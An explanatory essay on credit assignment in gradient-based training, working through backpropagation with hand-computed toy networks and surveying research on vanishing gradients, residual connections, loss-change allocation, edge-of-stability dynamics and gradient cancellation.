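# Credit assignment in gradient-based training: does an optimiser have any notion of why an update helps?

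## What is credit assignment, and what would it mean to know why an update helps?

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of a system, or which of its actions, were responsible for a result. It arises whenever something learns from outcomes, including at every step of training a neural network. When the network's answer is somewhat wrong, the training procedure has to turn that one error into separate adjustments for thousands or billions of internal numbers. Ananthaswamy, in *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?*, points out that the procedure is really assigning blame, though the usual term, "credit", covers both.

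### How a network trains

A neural network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each output of the layer below by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function called the activation function. The output of unit j is y_j = f(Σ w_ji · y_i), where w_ji is the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j, and f is the activation function. The graph of f can't be a straight line, because a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer. The bottom layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the top layer gives the output. The layers in between are called hidden layers. For a given layout, the weights (also called parameters) determine what the network computes, and training changes them.

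To change a network's parameters usefully, the training procedure needs a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. This measure is the loss, a single number that training lowers. For a photo classifier, the loss compares the network's output with the label a person gave the photo. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

In a toy example, a single unit with two weights scores photographs for the presence of a cow. It uses two measurements: x₁, how much cow-like outline the picture contains, and x₂, how much grass. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0.2. The first photograph shows a cow in a meadow with a hedge in front of half of it, so x₁ is 0.5, x₂ is 1, and the score is 0.3. The photograph is labelled "cow", so the score should have been 1, a shortfall of 0.7. The loss, defined as half the squared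 shortfall, is 0.245.

The next step is to calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. This response is a slope, and in a case this simple it equals minus the shortfall times the input, which gives −0.35 for the outline weight and −0.70 for the grass weight. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. The grass weight has twice the effect because the photograph contained twice as much grass as visible cow. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one per weight, at the weights' current values. Moving each weight against its slope by a tenth of the slope's size brings the weights to 0.235 and 0.27. The score for the same photograph rises to about 0.39 and the loss falls to about 0.19. This change to all the weights together is one update. Training repeats the cycle many thousands of times, usually on a batch of examples at once.

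Backpropagation computes the gradient, for networks of any depth, in one backward pass from the output to the input. The optimiser then turns the gradient into an update. In the toy case its rule was "a tenth of the slope, in the downhill direction". The common optimisers SGD, Adam and Muon differ in how they use the slopes. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which made backpropagation widely known, treats computing the gradient and updating the weights as separate steps. After deriving the slopes, it describes more than one way to use them, such as changing the weights after every example or adding up the slopes over all the examples and changing the weights once.

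Reed and Marks (1999) observe in *Neural Smithing* that people use "back-propagation" both for calculating the gradient and for the whole training algorithm built on it, although quite different update methods can use the same gradient. The narrow meaning is more useful for asking what information an optimiser has. An ordinary optimiser works from a gradient already computed from the photograph and the label, and never handles either directly.

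### Minsky's problem and its two forms

Marvin Minsky gave the credit assignment problem its classic statement in 1961. A chess game has a clear measure of success, winning or losing, but each win involves a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

The obvious proposal is to share credit equally, so that if a million decisions went into the win, each gets a millionth of the credit. Minsky granted that this works in machines whose decisions contribute more or less independently, but added that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems. When decisions depend on each other, the value of each one varies with the others, and equal shares don't reflect that.

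Minsky's example of what goes wrong was a machine by R. M. Friedberg, meant to learn to write programs for a very simple simulated computer. It generated random programs of 64 instructions and ran them. Each success raised the chance that the same instructions would reappear in the same positions. The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed much of this on credit assignment. A program works because groups of instructions work together, and an instruction that was essential in one successful program may be useless in the next, so keeping a separate tally for each instruction gives little useful information. He proposed breaking the task into subgoals with their own tests of success, and training on problems of gradually rising difficulty.

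Like Friedberg's scheme, gradient training gives every component its own number. But the slope for a weight holds for the values that all the other weights have at that moment, and the procedure recomputes it at every step. A weight can have a large negative slope now and a positive one a thousand steps later because the other weights have changed.

Minsky's chess example combines two problems that later researchers separated. Structural credit assignment is the problem of dividing credit among the parts of a system that jointly produced an output. The cow scorer poses only this problem, because every photograph has its own label, which shows whether the output was wrong but not which weights were responsible. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of dividing credit among successive actions when the result is known only at the end. If a chess player loses on move 60, the fatal mistake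 may have been on move 22, and the moves after it may have been excellent. A neural network that plays chess faces both problems, since someone training it has to establish which moves to discourage and then which weights to change to discourage them. Backpropagation addresses the structural problem, but the temporal problem needs further methods, which introduce their own errors.

### Why the early rules stopped at one layer

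The update in the toy example is the least mean squares (LMS) rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960 for a device called ADALINE, short for "adaptive linear neuron". ADALINE formed a weighted sum of its inputs and output +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, had a similar design, but its rule changed the weights only when the final answer was wrong. Both rules worked well, but on a narrow range of problems, because a single weighted sum can only divide its inputs with a straight cut.

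Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, report that one ADALINE with two on-off inputs can produce fourteen of the sixteen possible yes-or-no functions. The two it cannot produce are exclusive-or, which is on when exactly one input is on, and its opposite. With many inputs, an ADALINE can produce only a small fraction of the possible functions.

Adding one hidden unit is enough to let a network compute exclusive-or. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, gives an example in which the hidden unit turns on only if its total input exceeds 1.5, which happens when both inputs are on. The output unit turns on if its total input exceeds 0.5. It receives both inputs directly, each with a weight of 1, and the hidden unit with a weight of −2. If one input is on, the output unit's total is 1, so it turns on. If both are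 on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off.

So researchers knew that hidden units would help. What they lacked was a rule for training them, and two obstacles stood in the way.

The more basic one is that the training data contain no targets for hidden units. The LMS rule uses the difference between a unit's output and its target. For an output unit, the label is the target. Suppose the exclusive-or network, partway through training, wrongly comes on when both inputs are on. The label gives the correct output, "off", but not what the hidden unit should have done. Switching the hidden unit on would fix the mistake if its outgoing weight is already strongly negative. Lowering the direct weights from the inputs would also fix it, but would somewhat worsen the output for patterns the network already gets right. Widrow and Lehr call the lack of an error signal for hidden units the "fundamental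 difficulty" of adapting a layered network. In present-day terms, a unit's error signal is the slope of the loss with respect to its total input, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that input increased slightly.

The other obstacle was the hard threshold. Suppose a hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and a current total of 1.2. Raising one of its incoming weights by 0.01 leaves it off, so nothing further up the network changes. The slope is therefore zero until the total reaches the threshold, where the output jumps and no finite slope exists. ADALINE avoided this problem for a single unit by measuring its error on the weighted sum, before the threshold. This does not work for a hidden unit, because it affects the final answer only through its thresholded output. As late as the 1980s, Winter and Widrow, in *Madaline Rule II*, had to devise a separate algorithm for multilayer networks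 of ADALINEs because backpropagation cannot train units of this kind.

Engineers in the 1960s trained one layer and fixed the other by hand. In perceptrons, the feature detectors next to the input were fixed, whereas in Widrow and Hoff's Madaline, a machine made of many ADALINEs, the units next to the input adapted and sent their outputs to a fixed logic device such as an AND gate or a majority vote. Widrow's group at Stanford also tried to find rules for training several adaptive layers, but failed, and by Widrow and Lehr's account the laboratory then turned to adaptive filtering and signal processing for some twenty years. Minsky and Seymour Papert observed in 1969, in a point that Rumelhart and colleagues take up, that a simple rule is guaranteed to succeed on every problem solvable without hidden units, but that no equally powerful rule was available for networks with them. The solution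 was to replace thresholds with smooth curves and use the chain rule of calculus to calculate the missing error signals.

### Four senses of "why"

The training procedure has a slope for every weight. Whether that amounts to knowing why the network was wrong, and why a given update will correct it, depends on what "why" means. The word could mean at least four things here.

A full-sized version of the cow scorer is a network with many hidden layers that works directly from pixels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass. One update, computed from a picture of a cow in a meadow, raises the network's score for "cow" on that picture and lowers the loss. Why did the update help, in the sense of lowering the loss?

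Someone who asks why an update helps may be asking about *sensitivity*, meaning which weights mattered and how much. The answer is a number for each weight that measures how much the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly. The toy version had two such numbers, −0.35 and −0.70, and the full network has millions.

A question about *route* is about which computation a weight acted through to make its difference. Suppose one of the influential weights leads out of a hidden unit that responds to green texture. Strengthening it might raise the cow score because units further up combine green texture with a horizon into something like "farmland", which then counts towards "cow". Or it might help those units separate the animal's legs from the background. The slope could be the same in both cases, but what happens inside the network would be quite different, and so would its behaviour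 on a cow standing in snow.

*Property* concerns what it was about the data, here a photograph, that made the change a good one. The photograph contained both a cow and grass, and the label "cow" doesn't show which of them the update relied on. One way to find out what the update taught is to test it on pictures that separate the two, which we can do with the toy scorer. Before the update, an empty meadow (no outline, full grass) and a fully visible cow on a beach (full outline, no grass) both scored 0.20. Afterwards the meadow scores 0.27 and the beach cow 0.235. The update taught the scorer more about grass than about cows, although the label was "cow" and the loss on the training picture fell as it should. In a large network, the property may also be something nobody has a word for, such as a certain shade of green in the lower third of the frame.

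Finally, there is *purpose*, or what the change is for. A farmer who wants to count a herd would discard the lesson about grass, while a surveyor who uses cows as a rough sign of pasture might find it useful, even though both could train on the same photographs with the same labels. The question is whether anything in the training process itself, as distinct from the people who set it up, represents such a purpose and favours one update over another because of it.

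The answer may differ from one sense to the next. A person could know the exact slope for every weight in the network and still be unable to tell whether the last update was about cows or grass. Someone could also learn from the network's scores on empty meadows that it has picked up on grass, without knowing which units are involved.

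## How does backpropagation give each weight its share of the credit?

Backpropagation gives every hidden unit an error signal, which the learning rules of the 1960s could not do. The signal measures how the loss would change if the unit's total input rose slightly, and backpropagation computes it from the error signals of the units one layer up. This is enough to adjust the weights, so the algorithm never has to work out what a hidden unit should have output.

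### From the output back to the input

Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus. If raising a slightly raises b three times as much, and raising b raises c twice as much, then raising a raises c six times as much, because slopes multiply along a chain. When a influences c through several chains, the chains' products add up.

Unit j has total input z_j and output y_j = f(z_j). Its error signal, δ_j, is the slope of the loss with respect to z_j. In *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*, Alasmary (2026) works through the calculation one layer at a time, starting at the output layer.

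For an output unit, the loss is half the squared shortfall, so its slope with respect to the output is minus the shortfall, −(t_j − y_j), where t_j is the target. The output in turn responds to z_j at the rate f′(z_j), the steepness of the activation function at that point. Multiplying the two gives

δ_j = −(t_j − y_j) · f′(z_j).

A weight w_ji affects the loss only through z_j. Raising the weight by a small amount raises z_j by that amount times y_i, the activation coming in from below. So

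slope for w_ji = δ_j · y_i.

Each weight's credit is the activation entering the connection times the error signal of the unit it feeds into. In the cow scorer, the error signal was −0.7 and the inputs were 0.5 and 1, so the weights' credits were −0.35 and −0.70.

A hidden unit j has no target, but its output feeds every unit k in the layer above through a weight w_kj. Raising y_j raises z_k at the rate w_kj, and the loss responds to z_k at the rate δ_k, which the algorithm has already computed. Adding up these products over all the units above, and allowing for the steepness of unit j's own activation function, gives

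δ_j = f′(z_j) · Σ w_kj · δ_k.

The backward pass multiplies the error signal by the same weight that multiplied the unit's output in the forward pass. Once the algorithm has computed δ_j, it uses the second formula to find the slopes for the weights entering unit j, then moves down another layer.

A hard threshold would make the factor f′ zero and block every error signal. The classic replacement is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope at output y is y(1 − y). Many later networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

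The slopes for a whole layer form a grid with one row per receiving unit and one column per sending unit. The entry in row j and column i is δ_j · y_i, so the grid is the outer product of the error signals and the activations. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, but their slopes for a single example come from only 2,000 numbers. All the weights entering one unit share its error signal, so any difference between their slopes comes from the incoming activations. If one hidden unit responds to grass and another to a cow's outline, and both are equally active on a photograph, their weights into the same unit above have exactly the same slope.

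### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden ReLU units, and an output unit that adds up what it receives. The input is 2. The weights into the hidden units are 0.5 and −1, so their totals are 1 and −2, and their outputs are 1 and 0. The output weights are 1 and 3, so the network's output is 1 · 1 + 3 · 0 = 1. The target is 2, so the shortfall is 1 and the loss is 0.5.

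The backward pass starts with an error signal of −1 at the output. The first output weight received an activation of 1, so its slope is −1. The second received an activation of 0, so its slope is 0. One layer down, the first hidden unit is on, so its steepness is 1 and its error signal is 1 · (−1) · 1 = −1. Multiplying this by the input of 2 gives its input weight a slope of −2. The second hidden unit is off, so its steepness is 0, its error signal is 3 · (−1) · 0 = 0, and its input weight's slope is also 0.

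Yet changing the silent unit's input weight alone, from −1 to 1/6, would reduce the loss to zero. The unit would then output 1/3, which the output weight of 3 would turn into the missing 1. The gradient doesn't reflect this because it describes only the effect of small changes around the current weight, and the unit's output wouldn't change until the weight rose above 0. The gradient of zero is correct for small changes, but it doesn't measure how useful the unit could become.

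With a step size of 0.1, each weight moves downhill by a tenth of its slope. The predicted fall in the loss from that move is the size of the slope times the size of the move.

| Weight | Current value | Slope | Change | Predicted fall in loss | Actual fall if it alone changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input weight | 0.5 | −2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| First output weight | 1 | −1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
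| Second input weight | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second output weight | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Based on the slopes, the loss should fall by a total of 0.5. The output actually rises to 0.7 · 2 · 1.1 = 1.54, and the loss falls by 0.394 to about 0.106.

The prediction is wrong for two reasons. The loss curve flattens as the shortfall shrinks, so each further gain in output lowers the loss by less. The two weight changes also interact. Made separately, they would raise the output by 0.4 and 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.54, because the larger output weight multiplies a larger hidden activation. The combined fall in loss is 0.394, which is less than both the prediction and 0.415, the sum of the two falls measured separately.

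There is no one correct way to divide the 0.394 between the two weights. If the input weight changes first, it accounts for 0.32 and the output weight for 0.074. If the output weight changes first, it accounts for 0.095 and the input weight for 0.299. This is a small example of Minsky's difficulty with interdependent decisions. The gradient avoids it by treating each weight as if it moved alone and by an infinitesimal amount, which makes the interactions negligible. Real updates are finite and move every weight at once, so we can only find out how well the gradient predicts their effect by measuring it.

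Although the program computes the slopes one layer at a time, Alasmary warns that it has to compute all the error signals with the old weights before changing any weight. If it raised the first output weight to 1.1 before working out the hidden unit's error signal, that signal would be −1.1, and the input weight's slope would be −2.2. The resulting list would mix slopes computed with the old weight and slopes computed with the new one.

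### The price of a gradient

A simple alternative to backpropagation is to nudge each weight in turn, run the network again, and see how the loss changes. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, this takes n + 1 evaluations for a function of n variables, and the result is still inexact. A tiny nudge loses accuracy to rounding, while a large one introduces error because the loss curves. If one run through a network with a billion weights took a tenth of a second, computing a single gradient this way would take more than three years.

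Backpropagation takes little compute because it does a fixed amount of work per weight. The forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication. The backward pass needs about two more, one to send the error signal back through the weight and one to multiply the error signal by the incoming activation. Computing the whole gradient therefore takes roughly as much compute as three forward passes, however many weights there are.

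Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, report that computing a gradient backwards typically takes two to three times as much work as evaluating the function, and is guaranteed to take less than six times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times as common. Baydin and colleagues also timed the methods on a formula for the energy of a mixed fluid. Computing the gradient backwards took about twice as long as evaluating the formula, with either 8 or 50 variables. The nudging method took about 7 times as long with 8 variables and 29 times as long with 50. The backward method was also accurate to the limits of the computer's arithmetic.

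Backpropagation saves computation by merging paths. Alasmary's example network has three inputs, hidden layers of five and four units, and three outputs. A weight into the first hidden layer can influence the loss along twelve paths, through any of the four units in the second hidden layer and then any of the three outputs. But each of those four units already has an error signal that sums its three onward paths, so the algorithm adds only four terms. The difference grows quickly with depth. In a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output, a weight into the first hidden layer acts along 10²⁷ paths, too many for any computer to list.

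Backpropagation needs memory because its formulas use the activations from the forward pass. The program has to keep a record of these activations, which *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) describes as a "tape", until the backward pass has used them. When memory is short, the program can discard part of the record and recompute it later.

Several people discovered backpropagation independently. Baydin and colleagues trace its basic idea to the control theory of the late 1950s and 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki is usually cited as the first published description. It dealt with how rounding errors in a long calculation add up in the final result, and did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos treated the method more formally in his 1974 Harvard dissertation on prediction in the behavioural sciences. David Parker reinvented it in 1985,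 and the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it famous. According to Baydin and colleagues, Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making the discovery, and Werbos's work went unappreciated until Parker came across it.

Linnainmaa's version shows how little the mathematics assumes. In his problem, as in training, many intermediate quantities affect one final number, and the method computes how much each one affects it. The calculation is the same whether the final number measures an error, a rounding discrepancy or the energy of a fluid, and whether the goal is to lower or raise it.

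### Why credit fades in deep networks

The formula for a hidden unit multiplies the error signal by a weight and a steepness at every layer, so the signal that reaches the bottom of a deep network is a long product. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023), a survey of alternatives to backpropagation, compares it to a long product of ordinary numbers, which can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. Researchers call these outcomes vanishing and exploding gradients.

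Sigmoid units can easily make the error signal vanish because their slope, y(1 − y), is never more than 0.25, the value it reaches when the output y is 0.5. In a chain of ten sigmoid units joined by weights of 1, the error signal at the bottom is at most 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its size at the top. If the weights were 8 and each unit were at its steepest point, every layer would double the signal, making it about a thousand times larger at the bottom. Relu units that are on pass the signal through unchanged, which removes one cause of shrinkage, but the weights can still shrink or enlarge it, and units that are off block it.

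A vanishing gradient can be accurate in indicating that, at the current weights, small changes to the early layers would have almost no effect on the loss. Those layers then barely change, even though they may be computing nothing useful and the later layers depend on their output. As with the silent unit, a slope near zero is weak evidence that a part of the network has nothing to contribute.

The most widely used remedy for a shrinking error signal is to add residual connections to the network, which leaves the backpropagation algorithm unchanged. A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output, so if the block computes F(x), the next block receives x + F(x). The backward pass then multiplies the error signal by 1 + F′(x) at that block, where F′ is the slope of F. Suppose each of ten blocks has a slope of 0.1. Without residual connections, the error signal shrinks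 to a ten-billionth of its original size. With them, the factor at each block is 1.1, and the signal grows to about 2.6 times its original size.

For three residual blocks with slopes a, b and c, the product (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) expands to 1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc. Each of the eight terms is a route for the gradient, from the 1 that skips every block to the abc that goes through all three. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists several explanations of why residual networks train well. One, which it credits to Veit and colleagues (2016), is that the short routes carry the useful gradient. Another is that a residual block can more easily stay close to passing its input along unchanged, which concerns what the network can represent more than how credit travels. The explanations may well all be partly right.

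*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) goes too far in arguing that the added 1 stops the product from vanishing because every factor is at least 1. A block's slope can be negative, which makes its factor less than 1. Ten blocks with slopes of −0.9 would each have a factor of 0.1, and the signal would shrink just as badly as before. The shortcut does ensure that a block whose own slope is close to zero lets the signal through almost unchanged instead of cutting it off.

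Residual connections remain standard in large language models, according to *GHC* (2026). Zhu and colleagues (2025) had widened the single shortcut into several parallel streams, a design called hyper-connections. Each block still read one combined input from the streams and wrote one output back to them, and *GHC* proposes easing that bottleneck by splitting the block into parallel groups. However, *ResBM* (2026), whose design compresses the data passed between parts of a model, cautions that altering the shortcut can distort the gradient and bring back the instability the shortcut was meant to prevent. Ororbia argues more broadly that engineers added many components of modern networks, including the layers that rescale activations, largely to help with credit assignment rather than because the task required them.

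### What is left after the backward pass

The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for the individual examples. Alasmary shows that one matrix multiplication per layer produces this average. The program multiplies each example's error signals by the matching activations and adds up the products in the same operation, so it never stores the separate gradients.

Averaging the slopes over examples can hide errors, because opposite slopes cancel. If we add a second example to the small network above, with an input of 1 and a target of −1.5, the first hidden unit outputs 0.5 and the second stays off. The network's output is then 0.5, which is 2 too high. The slope is +1 for the first output weight and +2 for the first input weight, compared with −1 and −2 on the original example. The average slope is zero for every weight, so the update changes nothing, although the network is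 wrong on both examples. The optimiser would receive the same gradient if the network got both examples right.

The information needed to find each example's gradient is available during an ordinary backward pass, but ordinary training discards it, so getting the separate gradients takes extra work. Ian Goodfellow's *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (2015) notes that running backpropagation on one example at a time is slow because it gives up the parallel processing that makes batches fast. A better way is to save each example's error signals and layer inputs from the normal pass and combine them afterwards. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) applies this to networks for images, taking the outer product of each example's error signals and layer inputs.

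Backpropagation also discards the route by which a weight affected the loss. For example, the hidden unit that responds to green texture might feed a "farmland" unit and a unit that separates the animal's legs from the background. To compute the texture unit's error signal, the program calculates one product for each of these two units, say −0.3 for "farmland" and −0.1 for the legs. These products partly reveal the route, since they show how much of the texture unit's influence on the loss passes through each unit directly above it. The program then adds them and keeps only the total, −0.4. If the two products were swapped, the total would be the same, and so would the slopes of all the weights entering the texture unit. If they were −0.3 and +0.3, the total would be zero, and the texture unit would appear to have no effect even though it strongly affected the answer in two opposite ways.

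After the backward pass, the program no longer needs the activations and error signals and can free their memory. The optimiser receives only the sensitivities, one slope per weight, averaged over the batch.

Even during the pass, the network doesn't explicitly identify the property the update relied on. The activations record how strongly each unit responded to the photograph, but they don't label one response as grass and another as cow. Researchers have to supply that interpretation themselves. The trainer's purpose affects the backward pass only through the loss, whose slope at the output sets the first error signal. If a farmer and a surveyor trained identical networks for different purposes, but used the same labelled photographs and the same loss, both would get the same gradient.

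## How accurate is the credit, and how accurate must it be?

A real update has to improve the network on far more data than the batch its gradient came from, and it is too large for the slopes to predict its effect exactly. In the small network worked by hand, the loss fell by about a fifth less than the slopes predicted. The gap can be much larger in the networks people train in practice, but training usually still works.

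### What each weight contributed

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, measured the gap by splitting the change in the loss at each training step among the individual weights. They called a weight's part of the change its Loss Change Allocation, or LCA. Roughly,

LCA of a weight = slope of the loss for that weight × change in that weight.

The sum of these products over all the weights approximates the change in the loss. The optimiser moves the weights using slopes from one batch, but the slope in this formula comes from the whole training set, so LCA measures how the move affected the loss on all the training data. Lan and colleagues say that a weight "helped" if its LCA is negative, meaning that its movement lowered the loss, and "hurt" if its LCA is positive.

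The gradient changes as the weights move, so the team averaged it over the step. They calculated it at the start, middle and end of the straight line from the old weights to the new, counted the middle value four times, and added more points if the result was still too inaccurate. For the small network, where no single division of the credit is correct, this method divides the total fall of 0.3942 into 0.3076 for the input weight and 0.0866 for the output weight.

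The averaging makes the estimates far more accurate. When Lan and colleagues used only the slopes at the start of each step, the predicted fall in loss for one image network, a ResNet-20, was almost thirteen times the real one. Across all their cases, the overestimate ranged from 75% to more than 4,000%. With averaging, the error was below 0.3% in every case. The gradient at the start of a step was therefore a very poor predictor of how much a full-sized step would reduce the loss. It always overestimated the reduction, because the loss tends to curve upwards along the step.

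The team trained four small image classifiers, two on handwritten digits from MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each network separately with Adam and with SGD, which moves the weights against the batch's gradient. The SGD runs also used momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into each update. The table gives the average share of weights that helped in a step, excluding weights whose LCA was zero.

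| Network | Images | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer fully connected | MNIST | 57.8% | 55.8% |
| LeNet | MNIST | 54.0% | 51.8% |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 50.7% | 50.3% |

Almost half the weights were moving the wrong way at any given step. Most weights helped in about half the steps and hurt in the rest, and in the ResNet a weight reversed direction once every 6.7 steps on average. The share of the ResNet's weights that helped stayed between 50.3% and 51.6% under reasonable changes to the step size, momentum or batch size. Lan and colleagues list three possible causes: an unrepresentative batch, momentum that carries a weight past the point where it should have turned, and steps too large for the curvature of the loss.

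The loss falls as long as the helpful movements outweigh the harmful ones in total, so training can work even when only 50.7% of weights help. That share counts every weight equally, however much it helped or hurt. The LCA values had heavy tails, meaning that a few weights had far larger effects than a bell curve would predict.

Whole layers could also raise the loss. Over ten runs of the ResNet with SGD, the first and last layers consistently did so, measured by their total LCA over training, while every layer in between lowered it. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values stopped it from raising the loss, but the neighbouring layers then lowered the loss by less, and the final result was no better. Freezing the last layer did improve the final loss, as did training it with a step size ten times smaller.

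Noise can't explain why a layer moves the wrong way on average, because batch gradients are right on average. Lan and colleagues proposed that the last layer was lagging behind the others. If each weight swings back and forth across its own valley in the loss, the movement of the other weights changes that valley's shape. A weight that reacts late may climb a steep wall and come back down after the others have flattened it, so the descent lowers the loss by less than the climb raised it.

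They tested this by changing only the last layer's momentum. With a momentum of 0.9, the information in an update is nine steps old on average. As they cut this delay to zero, the layer went almost linearly from hurting to helping a great deal, and the neighbouring layers eventually began to hurt instead. This is good evidence that timing matters, but the pattern isn't universal, since every layer helped in the two MNIST networks trained with SGD and in AllCNN trained with Adam.

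Later researchers have applied the method to somewhat larger models, mostly to answer other questions. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, used it on a standard translation model, with fresh batches in place of the full training set. They found that the last layers of the model's encoder and decoder contributed more than most other layers, and that the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) contributed little. But they averaged LCA over groups of weights, so their results don't show how many individual weights helped.

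Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, questioned whether credit should be assigned to single weights. For each example, they assigned it to directions, which are combinations of weights that move together. One of their models, with 9 million weights, learned to add three-digit numbers. They grouped the digits of the answers by how the credit for them developed. When the credit was based on single weights, 79% of the digits in the purest group needed a carry, compared with 97% when it was based on directions. So some of what looks like noise in individual weights may be an orderly change spread over many weights. Neither team repeated the count of weights that helped, and it remains unclear whether barely half would help in a model with billions of weights.

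### Why training overshoots

In the simplest kind of training, where every step uses the whole training set and there is no momentum, the swinging happens because the steps are too large for the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss for a single weight x is ½Sx², a bowl with curvature S. With a step size of η, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, that factor is below −1, so every step lands on the opposite side of the bowl, higher up than before. In a network, the curvature depends on the direction in which the weights move, and its largest value over all directions is called the sharpness. A sharpness above 2/η should therefore make training diverge.

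*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), which named the phenomenon, reports that the sharpness rises until it crosses 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovers around that value while the loss keeps falling in the long run. Cutting the step size partway through training raised this limit, and the sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped at the new limit.

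In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) explain what prevents the blow-up. A loss of ½yx² for two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism. The loss has a valley along x = 0, and y is the curvature across it. With a step size of 0.1, the swings across the valley grow while y is above 20. If x starts at 1 and y at 21, the first step takes x to −1.1 and the second to about 1.2. But the slope for y is x²/2, which is positive on both sides of the valley, so every step also lowers y, and wider swings lower it faster. After ten steps, y is just below 20 and x is about 1.8, and from then on the swings shrink. The loss rises from 10.5 to about 33 before it starts to fall.

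The same thing happens in a full network. If the weights are a distance x from the centre of the valley, along the direction u of greatest curvature, the gradient there is approximately

gradient at the centre + x · S · u + ½x² · (gradient of the sharpness).

The middle term changes sign with x, so it drives the swings and averages out over them. The last term has the same sign on both sides, so each swing moves the weights slightly towards a region of lower sharpness, even though the loss contains no sharpness term.

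Cohen and colleagues turned this into an equation for the average path, which they call the central flow:

average movement = −η · [gradient of the loss + ½σ² · (gradient of the sharpness)].

Here σ² is the average of x², the squared width of the swings. Its value is the one that makes the second term just strong enough to stop the sharpness from rising past 2/η. In the paper's experiments, this calculated value matched the measured size of the swings, and the central flow stayed close to the real path of training, while a path that followed only the gradient drifted away. The loss along the central flow falls steadily, even while the measured loss goes up and down.

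Their derivation is informal and doesn't explain why the sharpness tends to rise. It also covers only full-dataset training with plain gradient descent or simplified relatives of Adam. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, have since derived central flows for momentum and for Adam itself, and found that these track real training on representative networks.

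This may explain Lan and colleagues' near-even split. In a direction whose curvature is exactly 2/η, a step crosses the valley and ends at the same height on the opposite wall, so it doesn't reduce the loss even though the slope at the start was correct. Lasting progress comes from slow movement along the valley floor, which is small compared with the swings between the walls. In ordinary training, random batches and momentum also add errors, so the split probably has several causes.

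### When the examples cancel out

Even a perfectly sized step can achieve little if the examples in the batch pull against one another. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained language models with 14 million to 472 million weights and found that improvement slowed abruptly early in training. They asked whether the changes in loss on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) were getting smaller or were cancelling out. Their measure of cancellation is

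1 − |sum of the changes| / (sum of the sizes of the changes).

If the loss falls by 0.5 on one token and rises by 0.3 on another, the net change is 0.2 out of a total movement of 0.8, so the cancellation is 0.75. During the slowdown, the average size of the per-token changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would have cut progress by a factor of 1.5. Cancellation rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which cut it by a factor of ten, as the gradients of individual tokens increasingly opposed one another. Larger models were less affected, with the slowdown beginning at a loss of 3.16 in the largest model and 4.05 in the smallest.

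*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that late in training, a growing share of examples produce updates that move the model away from its final weights. Such updates could still lower the loss at the time, so this doesn't prove they are harmful.

In the cases so far, the gradient still contains a usable signal, but in a task called parity it contains almost none. Each input is a string of 30 bits, labelled according to whether the number of ones in a secret subset of the positions is odd or even. The network has to learn the rule from examples, and there are 2³⁰ possible subsets, or about a billion.

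*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) argues that the gradient hardly depends on which subset is secret. With a squared-error loss, a weight's slope on one input is the output's error times the output's sensitivity to that weight. The label affects the average slope only through the average of label × sensitivity, which measures how well the two are correlated. How much the gradient depends on the secret subset is therefore limited by how strongly the sensitivity can correlate with the labels from a billion different rules.

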